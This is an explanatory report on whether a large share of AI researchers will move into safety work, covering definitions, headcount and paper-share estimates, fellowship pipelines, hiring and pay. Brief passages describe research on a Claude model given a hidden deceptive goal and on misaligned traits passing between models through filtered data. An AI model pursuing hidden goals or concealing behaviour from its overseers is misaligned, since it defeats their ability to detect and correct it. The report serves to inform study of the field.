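# Will a large share of AI researchers move to safety work, and what would it change?

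## What would count as a shift to safety work

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, build and study computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Most try to make these systems more capable or put them to use. A small minority try to keep them from doing harm, which is usually called AI safety work. Could that minority become a large share of the field within a few years?

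By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Whether moves like this add up to a shift depends on who counts as a safety worker and how large a group safety workers are compared with. People in the field disagree about who counts and often don't state the comparison group.

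### What AI researchers do

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers make one in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. In much of the research, someone changes the data or the training method, trains a small model, compares it with an unchanged one, and tries the change on a larger model if the change helped.

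Capability work is research or engineering mainly aimed at making AI systems able to do more. For example, a pre-training researcher chooses the texts in the training data and their proportions, and judges success by how much prediction error falls for a given amount of computing power. A reinforcement learning engineer might collect ten thousand broken programs, write an automatic test for each, and train the model to repair more of them.

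Safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one such job in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with an open goal of giving helpful answers and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to know whether the usual training, which uses human judgements of the model's answers to steer its behaviour, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him that the training might remove it every time. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

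Andrea Vallone, by contrast, led research at OpenAI on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

Hubinger and the reinforcement learning engineer both spend their days training models, but they are trying to bring about different things, which is why the two definitions rest on aims. But an aim is harder to observe than a job title. Joe Carlsmith, who spent years investigating AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. This might count as safety work, because a well-behaved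 model is less likely to do harm. Such a model is also a better product, and a colleague could do the same task for that reason alone. Anyone who counts by main aim has to judge what each of them is mainly trying to achieve. Counting by team name avoids that judgement but sometimes misclassifies people.

### The dispute over the field's boundary

Researchers also disagree about which harms qualify. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. A study of algorithmic bias then belongs to the same field as an attempt to keep a superhuman system under control.

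Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that the field professes the Safety Conception but works by a different definition. They distinguish the manifest concept (what people think governs their use of a word) from the operative one (what in fact governs it). Many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked. Yet the stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many of them publish, is the danger that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation, and work on bias, privacy or misinformation is often treated as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. They also describe an Engineering Conception, on which AI safety means applying the methods of safety engineering: identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the risk. That would exclude theoretical arguments about the goals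 of advanced systems and proposals to license large models, both of which people worried about catastrophe tend to regard as central.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition of AI safety should explain what the recognised research programmes have in common, and they point out that model evaluation, interpretability and oversight research all make sense as ways of preventing harm. They also think a definition should help to reduce harm, and they argue that a narrow one keeps useful people out of funding decisions and policy discussions. They deny that their own definition covers everything, and say it leaves out plenty of research on AI and ethics, such as work on whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately, or on how AI might help people to flourish.

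The reply is valid, but it does not make the wide definition a good way to count researchers. Someone who wants to know how many people work on controlling very capable systems learns little from a total that also includes specialists in the environmental impact of training.

The choice of boundary greatly affects any count of papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favour an inclusive definition. They think that tying safety to existential risk (the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples human civilisation) excludes researchers who come to the subject from elsewhere, misleads the public, and provokes resistance among people who doubt the forecasts. They searched two databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential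 papers. After dropping papers that had no clear aim of making AI safe or whose results mattered only to one special application, they kept 383, or about 14%.

The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes research on whether an AI agent would accept correction. A believer in the Catastrophic Conception would give more weight to the second group than the first. The search also ended in November 2023 and mostly did not cover preprints and online forums, where much of the narrower field publishes, so the total of 383 papers is a poor guide to the size of safety research under any definition.

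Safety work can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs by studying its internal computations), monitoring of models in use, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon. The broad definition adds security, safeguards against misuse, and governance. Research on bias or privacy also aims to prevent harm, so anyone who counts safety work by the broad definition has to say whether they include it.

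### One engineer, two counts

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An engineer at one of them might work to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. She would control who can log in to the training computers, look for flaws in the company's software and stage mock break-ins.

She does no safety work in the narrow sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety, which deals with unintended failures of a system, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks on it and uses different methods. She defends against human attackers, and most of her skills would be equally useful at a bank.

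She counts as a safety researcher in the broad sense. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) acknowledges that safety and security require different expertise, but treats security as often a precondition for safety. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and can try to train away its good behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report*, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* cites as an example of the broad usage, also includes malicious use under safety.

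Asking a researcher about her aim may not settle whether her work counts as safety work. Mathur describes how Anthropic's new restricted computing clusters make model weights harder to steal, and how the company also plans to use such clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Those secrets are commercial property, so an engineer who fears a catastrophe could guard the same machine as one who fears a competitor.

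News reports already blur the line between narrow safety work and related work such as security. Mathur listed four kinds of project, including security, for the hundred or so people Anthropic was moving, but Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, wrote that they would join the company's "safety team". Neither account gives enough detail to tell how many of them would do safety work in the narrow sense. If a company has 1,000 technical staff, with 60 on narrow safety work and another 50 on security, its safety share is 6% without the security staff and 11% with them.

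### A share of what?

The safety share is a fraction:

s = S / N

The share of AI researchers doing safety work is S/N, where S is the number of people doing safety work and N is the number of all AI researchers in a stated population. Both can be counted as people or as full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one, as long as S and N use the same unit. Everyone in S must also be in N. If S includes governance lawyers but N includes only machine learning researchers, the share will be too high. The share rises only if S grows faster than N. If a field goes from 100 safety researchers among 1,000 to 150 among 2,000, the number of safety researchers grows by 50%, but their share falls from 10% to 7.5%.

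The question depends on which researchers N includes. If N is all published AI researchers, the question is what a worldwide discipline chooses to study. Many of these researchers are professors and doctoral students who will never train a frontier model, and they choose subjects partly based on grants, supervisors and what journals accept. If N is technical staff at frontier companies, the question is mostly what a handful of employers want done, which can change in a week.

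The people who train the largest models are a much smaller group, and counting only them shows how work is divided among those closest to the systems. Some safety work goes on inside the training teams, such as improving reinforcement learning tasks to make a model better aligned. But a pre-training researcher who leaves for a separate alignment team may no longer be counted in N, so the move would shrink the denominator without adding to S. The sensible fix is to count the safety staff who work on the same models as part of the group.

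The same hundred people are a very different share of each group they could be measured against. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue per employee over the last 12 months was $6.6 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a staff of roughly 5,000 or somewhat more, though the periods do not quite match. A hundred people would then be about 2% of everyone at the company, including sales and legal staff. They would be a larger share of its technical staff, a larger share still of those who train its models, and a negligible share of the world's published AI researchers.

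### Four ways the number can rise

S can grow through new entrants, who begin their research careers in safety, and through career changers, established researchers who choose to switch from capability work or from another field such as physics. It can also grow through reassignment, when an employer moves existing staff from capability or product work to safety work, and through relabelling, when people start calling existing work safety work without changing it.

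New entrants, career changers and reassigned staff all add effort, but relabelling does not. If a company renames its fraud team "AI safety", S goes up by the size of the team even though its members do the same work as before. Switching a survey from the narrow sense to the broad one between editions has the same effect, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Moves between employers can also be misleading. When Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, Anthropic gained a safety researcher and OpenAI lost one, so the total number in the field didn't change.

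A researcher who switches from capability work to safety work, by choice or on instruction, raises the number of safety researchers without changing the total number of AI researchers. A graduate or former physicist who enters the field to work on safety raises both numbers, so the safety share rises slightly less.

### How large, and how soon

This report uses three thresholds for "a large share" of AI researchers: 10%, 20% and 50%. It takes "a few years" to mean three, or until roughly the end of 2029. Other reasonable people would choose different figures. At 10%, safety would be an ordinary specialism, and most researchers would have colleagues working in it. At 50%, it would employ as many people as all other AI research combined, including the large amount that is neither safety nor frontier capability work, such as software for reading medical scans.

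The number of people needed to reach each threshold depends on whether they switch from other AI research or come from outside the field. If S of N researchers do safety work, raising the share to t requires tN − S others to switch. If all the growth comes from outside the field, it requires (tN − S) / (1 − t) newcomers, because each one also increases N. The table shows both numbers for a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 200 of whom (2%) do safety work at the start.

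| Target share | Researchers who must switch | Or newcomers who must join | Yearly growth in S over three years, by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 889 | 71% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 2,250 | 115% |
| 50% | 4,800 | 9,600 | 192% |

The last column assumes that N stays constant. If N grows by 20% a year, S has to grow by about 105% a year to reach even the 10% mark. Whether people switch to safety from within the field or arrive from outside makes only a modest difference at the lower thresholds, but a large one at 50%, because reaching 50% through newcomers alone would require them to almost double the field and all go into safety.

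## How many people do safety work now

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people do AI safety work by counting them organisation by organisation. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in 2022, gave about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. His September 2025 count gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

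He defines technical research as machine learning experiments and conceptual work that bear directly on safety. Non-technical work covers governance, policy and "meta-level" work, such as counting safety researchers. This division differs from the one between narrow and broad safety work. For example, his technical list includes a few small AI security companies, but an engineer who protects model weights at a frontier company probably appears in neither total.

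### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. For each one, he checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he described as an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

The technical list has about 70 entries. Excluding organisations that had closed, it totals 620 full-time equivalents in one version and 604 in another. The list included Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader noticed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The four companies together have 90, about 15% of the total. Most of the other entries are university groups, non-profits and start-ups with fewer than 20 people, and a few are a single researcher.

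The non-technical list has between 45 and 49 organisations, with roughly 500 full-time-equivalent staff. The largest are the European AI Office, with 50, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, with 40. About 80 of the 500 work for advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Few people on this list build or study AI models, so only the technical total is very useful for estimating the share of AI researchers who work on safety.

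### How fast the total is growing

Technical staff doubled in three years, which gives a yearly growth rate of

(600 / 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26%

The same sum gives 71% for non-technical staff and 40% for the two together.

Some of this apparent growth comes from better searching, because McAleese missed some groups on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022. If all the listed groups that existed in 2022 had as many staff then as in 2025, they would have had about 400 FTEs in total, and technical staff would have grown by only about 16% a year. Several of these groups have grown quickly, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 26%.

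McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. He assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year, while the curve gives about 50. McAleese agreed that his early figures were too high, which means the fitted rate is too low for the whole period.

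If the field stayed the same size, the number of people doing safety work would have to grow 71% a year to rise from 2% of the field to 10% in three years. Only the non-technical total grew that fast, and the rates for technical staff were far lower.

### Who is missing

Readers mostly complained that the totals were too low. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese listed at 10 FTEs, said the true figure was about 18. He also objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research full time without using that label, and the list omitted several Chinese institutes that do use it.

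McAleese accepted this. He said he was using employment at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends half her time on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods. He had counted her as zero, although she does half an FTE of safety work. He considered adding an "other" category for such people.

Some of the figures were also too high. The non-technical list put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Most commenters still expected the omissions to outweigh the excess. One of them noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up between his two counts, and calculated that the true 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% higher, or between 930 and 1,240 technical FTEs.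 McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from his new assumption about constant staffing, which weakens the inference.

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks. It objects that McAleese's total of 1,100 covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Its guide *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate and adds that some of these people work on dangers other than power-seeking AI. Neither guide shows a calculation. 80,000 Hours also counts people, while McAleese counts full-time equivalents, so a professor who spends one day a week on safety might add one to 80,000 Hours' total and a fifth to McAleese's.

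There is some reason to take the larger number seriously, because 80,000 Hours recommends careers in AI safety partly on the grounds that few people have them, and a high estimate weakens that case. It has also been open about its uncertainty. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reports that 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that 300 people worked on existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

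### Counting papers instead

Counting papers avoids the problem of labels, because a safety paper counts no matter who employs its authors. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten large conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They wanted to show that safety research ignores harm to Black people, but their data also show what share of the whole field's papers are about safety.

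A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or other. Safety included only attempts to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A second pass with longer instructions dropped any paper in which safety was only a minor topic.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
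| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share in 2025 was about the same at the machine learning and language conferences (6.4%) as at the ethics conferences (5.9%). The ethics conferences are small, though, and published only 27 of the 1,282 safety papers.

A thirteenfold rise in five years is much faster than the growth in McAleese's technical staff, but it depends on how strict the second pass was, and that was the least reliable step. When Silva and Oduro ran a different model on a sample, its labels matched the first model's on 85% of papers, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers with conflicting labels and chose the original label for 29, which is reassuring, though she was checking her own study.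 Without the second pass, the share would be 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, rising from a little over 2% to about 8%, or roughly fourfold. The gain is about six percentage points with or without the second pass, so it is the safer number to use.

The rise looks even slower when ethics papers are included. These papers, which include work on bias and privacy, made up about 6% of the total in 2025. Counting them all as safety work gives a combined share of 12%, up from 5% in 2020.

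Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found higher shares with a different method. They studied five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington), chosen for their large contributions to AI research. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A language model classified 1,178 of these, or about 12%, as dealing with safety and reliability.

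Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues counted fractionally. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability accounted for 438 of 3,578 academic papers, or 12%, and 255 of 1,527 corporate papers, or 17%. Counting whole papers gives 11.5% and 15%, so the method makes little difference to the share. Fractional counting matters more for comparing institutions, because it stops a company from getting full credit for a paper when it employs only one of several authors.

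These figures are higher than Silva and Oduro's mainly because Strauss and colleagues count different research. They include any research that makes models more reliable, which Silva and Oduro put in a separate class, and exclude AI research unrelated to generative models. They also exclude China and every university outside their six.

The corporate figure also mostly reflects one company, Google DeepMind, which wrote 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the company may be withholding research from competitors. If a company stops publishing its capability work but keeps publishing its safety work, safety's share of its papers will rise even if nobody there changes jobs.

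### Why papers grew faster than staff

Safety papers at the ten conferences roughly doubled every year from 2020 to 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff at safety organisations grew by at most a quarter a year. Safety researchers did not become several times as productive. Some probably began submitting to conferences work they would once have posted on a forum, but a more likely explanation for most of the gap is that people outside the safety organisations started writing safety papers. For example, a doctoral student who writes one paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and two on making it faster adds to the count of safety papers but not to the count of safety staff.

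Some of the growth also comes from the rules for sorting papers. Silva and Oduro count research on attacks as reliability work if the target is a narrow image classifier, and as safety work if it is a large language model. Suppose a researcher spent 2020 looking for tiny changes to a photograph that make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and 2025 looking for text that makes a chatbot ignore its instructions. Her methods and motives might be much the same, but only her later papers are in the safety total. This is close to relabelling, though it results from the sorting rules and not from anything she did. The later work may still be more useful for preventing harm, since chatbots have far more users.

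### What safety researchers study

The subjects of safety research have also changed. Among the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, the share about interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The combined share about more practical subjects rose from 18% to 60%. These subjects are attacking models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), defending them, training them to behave, and testing them for harmful behaviour. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

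Interpretability's share of safety papers fell, but the number of interpretability papers grew. In 2020 they made up 55.9% of only 34 safety papers, or 19 papers, and their 2025 share works out to more than 400. Agent foundations stayed roughly the same size, going from 6 papers to about 8, while the other areas grew.

Most of the newcomers work on large language models that people already use, which probably made it easier to enter the field. A machine learning researcher who knows how to fine-tune a model can write a paper on alignment training without learning a new field. She can also measure her results on a benchmark, and 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics of some kind. Work on agent foundations requires a different education, and success is much harder to recognise.

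Conference papers are a poor guide to some of the work that people worried about catastrophe care about most. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risks, or control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Just 11 were about dangerous capabilities. However, McAleese's list has 100 FTEs, about a sixth of his technical total, at the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in evaluating models. Organisations like these often publish reports on their own websites, and Silva and Oduro did not collect such reports, nor did they collect workshop papers or preprints.

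### The total number of AI researchers

The total number of AI researchers is less certain than the number who work on safety. The ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025. Papers in this field usually have several authors, and some people write many papers, so a reasonable guess is that 50,000 different people wrote them. McAleese's 620 technical FTEs would be 1.2% of that total. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, and all of them do research, they would be 6%. Including everyone who publishes on AI in journals and at smaller conferences would make both shares smaller.

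Accepted papers at the ten conferences also grew, by 24% a year between 2020 and 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, safety organisations have grown about as fast as the field, or slightly more slowly, and their share of it has hardly changed. All of the increase in the safety share of papers would then have come from people outside those organisations.

Total staff at the frontier companies has grown even faster. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, an increase of 78% a year. McAleese's estimate of 15 technical safety researchers there would be 0.5% of its 2025 staff, but that is probably too low. He included only teams that work on safety full time and inferred their size from published research agendas and results, which misses people who publish little or divide their time. One reader said that Google DeepMind's safety team, which McAleese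 put at 30, had more than 40 people.

Such a list can go out of date quickly. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in September 2025. Fourteen months later, the company had already moved dozens of people to safety work and was moving about a hundred more, who alone equaled a sixth of the technical safety staff he had found worldwide. These figures suggest that perhaps 200 people there do safety work in the broad sense, or about 4% of the roughly 5,000 total staff implied by its share-offering prospectus. A share of technical staff would be more informative. If half the employees are technical, it is about 8%, close to the 10% mark, though security staff may make up a good part of the 200.

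The table sets these measures side by side. "Too low" means that the true share of the stated population is probably higher.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Share | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical staff, 2025 | 620 FTEs | 50,000 conference authors (a guess) | 1.2% | Too low: misses researchers outside safety organisations |
| 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" | 3,000 people | 50,000 conference authors (a guess) | 6% | Too high: includes governance staff and part-timers |
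| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | 1,282 papers | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 6.4% | Too low for the broad sense; too high as a share of people's time if many authors only dabble |
| Silva and Oduro, with ethics added, 2025 | 2,495 papers | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 12% | Too high unless bias and privacy count as safety |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities, 2020–25 | 438 papers | 3,578 generative AI papers | 12% | Too high: includes general reliability research |
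| Strauss and colleagues, companies, 2020–25 | 255 papers | 1,527 generative AI papers | 16–17% | Too high: companies may withhold capability work |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 15 FTEs | 3,000 employees | 0.5% | Too low: misses part-time and unpublished work, and the denominator includes non-technical staff |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | About 200 people | 5,000 employees | 4% | Too low for technical staff; too high for the narrow sense |

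## Why individual researchers enter safety work or stay out

A machine learning researcher can write a safety paper without changing jobs, and many now do. Moving into safety research full time takes longer and fails more often. The usual route is a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project for about three months. People who track these programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, three or four times the number of technical staff McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier.

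### Getting a fellowship

MATS, probably the best-known programme, pairs fellows with mentors from frontier companies, government institutes and non-profits. Some companies run their own programmes. Fellows at Anthropic used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after strict filtering of the data. A developer who trains one model on another's output might therefore pass on a fault that nobody can see in the text.

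Places on such projects are scarce. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Many other programmes accept fewer than 3%.

A language model first screened out about 200 of the 2,203. Automated grading against written criteria then removed nearly 1,200 more, and mentors chose from the 804 who remained. For experimental research, the largest track, the grade was

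score = 0.50·m·R + 0.35·T + 0.15·C

where R is research skill, T is technical ability and C covers soft skills. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Take two applicants with equal marks on everything, one from safety research and one from a distant field. The second gets 80% of the first one's score. A capability researcher would probably count as adjacent and get 92.5%. This is defensible, because a mentor has only ten or twelve weeks and wants someone who can start at once, but it does work against career changers.

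Applying also takes a lot of time. One unsuccessful applicant, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), logged 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Another newcomer recalled in *Stop Applying And Get To Work* that applications took up most of the first seven months of trying full-time to enter the field. A student may accept that, but a researcher with a demanding job and a one-in-eighteen chance has more reason to give up early.

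Some programmes nevertheless take fewer people than they have room for, presumably because their selectors think the remaining applicants fall short. The selectors probably turn down some people who would have done the work well, and they may do so often, since even good selection methods predict later performance only moderately well and reviewers with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each.

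### What happens to the graduates

MATS has trained 446 fellows. It reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

An earlier survey breaks such a figure down. In 2024, as Richards reported, 72 alumni of the first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were working independently, which can mean living on a grant or savings. The 78% may also be too high, because people who had left the field had less reason to reply. If all of the 54% who didn't reply had left, the true figure would be 36%, though that is surely too pessimistic.

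Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, avoided the problem of alumni not responding by looking at the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, mostly through LinkedIn. He also found that about 80% worked in AI safety. But he did the count quickly and judged by eye who qualified, without a formal definition. Alumni who have lost interest may also leave the fellowship off their profiles. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so the 80% may partly reflect people moving from one temporary post to the next.

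A few graduates end up in capability work. One of Richards's respondents (1.4%) chose that description. MATS separately mentions two alumni in pre-training at Anthropic, one of whom combined it with alignment. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, though some of them may do security or policy.

### More graduates than jobs

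*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Of the 3,654 advertisements, 1,571 called for research skills, or about 520 a year. Since 414 of those also called for policy skills, perhaps 390 a year were mainly technical.

If every 2026 graduate wanted a research job, there would be four or five graduates for each advertisement, not counting applicants from earlier years or doctoral programmes. The true ratio is probably lower, because many employers fill posts without advertising, some advertisements lead to several hires, and hiring has grown. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from 80,000 Hours, reported an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. But even if the number of research posts in 2026 were twice the three-year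 average, there would still be two graduates for each.

The 80% placement rate comes from much smaller classes. If it held for 2,000 or 2,500 graduates, it would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field in a year. McAleese's total for the field, including non-technical staff, was 1,100. Unless employers expand enormously, either the rate will fall or many more graduates will work independently, start organisations or take another fellowship.

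Most of these graduates are also junior, and few employers are looking for junior people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 open posts at eight safety organisations on one day in June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. Conor Barnes was more encouraging in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, concluding that initiative and a willingness to learn often matter more than ten years' experience. *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, helps reconcile the two findings. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers. They wanted people who could run a piece of work by themselves from the start, and a few impressive projects could be enough to prove it.

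Employers are short of supervisors, so they want researchers who can work independently. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees explained that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with money for more staff may still be unable to take them on. A bad hire would also do an organisation serious harm, and employers put most trust in having worked with a candidate or in a recommendation from a colleague they know. A fellowship provides this kind of evidence. MATS (2026) analysed a later alumni survey in which 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor.

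The shortage of supervisors limits how fast the field can grow by training juniors. Suppose each supervisor can train three juniors at a time, and juniors need three years before they can supervise. Even if nobody leaves, the number of supervisors can at most quadruple in three years, or grow 59% a year. Raising safety from 2% to 10% of a field of constant size in that time would require growth of 71% a year. These assumptions are invented, but the example shows why an experienced capability researcher who switches is worth more to the field than one extra junior, because she may be able to supervise within months.

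Experienced people also struggle to get in, at least if they come from far outside the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Thirteen of the professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. One employer received 670 applications for a single position, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test values actually tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended.

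Most of the 18 had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted frustrated people, and they came from fields including law, health care and government. A senior machine learning engineer's record is easier to judge. If she already works at a frontier company, she may not have to persuade strangers at all. The people MATS interviewed said these companies fill many of their practical safety posts from their own engineering staff.

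### Pay and equity

No non-profit could match what the best-paid AI researchers earn. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that competition for staff had pushed pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A fellow at MATS gets $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. That is attractive to a recent graduate, but it is a very large pay cut for someone with a mortgage and unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving.

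But a researcher can often take up safety work without leaving her company, and her shares are worth as much on the alignment team as on the pre-training team. Curi's figures don't separate safety work from capability work, so they can't show whether a frontier company pays its capability researchers more. They do suggest that money discourages moves to non-profits, universities and governments much more than moves to a safety team within the same company. Company pay can also draw safety researchers away from non-profits, which leaves the total number of safety researchers unchanged.

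Some people give up the money anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, NDTV reported. At least three of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left secure, well-paid jobs without a safety job lined up.

A worried researcher may also stay where she is because she has influence there. Companies pay well and compete hard for the few people who can improve the best models, so those people can make demands. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Someone with that sort of influence might reasonably think she can do more for safety by keeping her capability job, and counts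 of safety workers would not include her.

### Publication, computing power and grants

Academic researchers need to publish papers that other people cite, and they can now do that in safety research. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations in total, an average of nearly 50 per paper. At AI companies, safety may even be the better choice for someone who wants to publish. If Strauss and colleagues are right that Google DeepMind has begun to withhold research from competitors, a capability researcher there risks spending years on results she can't publish. This removes one of the old objections to safety work, though it doesn't make the field more prestigious overall.

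Limited access to models keeps some kinds of safety work inside AI companies. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing power, nearly double the previous round's rate. This is plenty for experiments on small models but far too little to train a large one. Some problems also arise only in commercial products. For example, a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and the people MATS interviewed thought that nobody could study this properly from outside. A researcher who wants to do such work has to join a company that also does capability work, which some people who worry about AI are unwilling to do.

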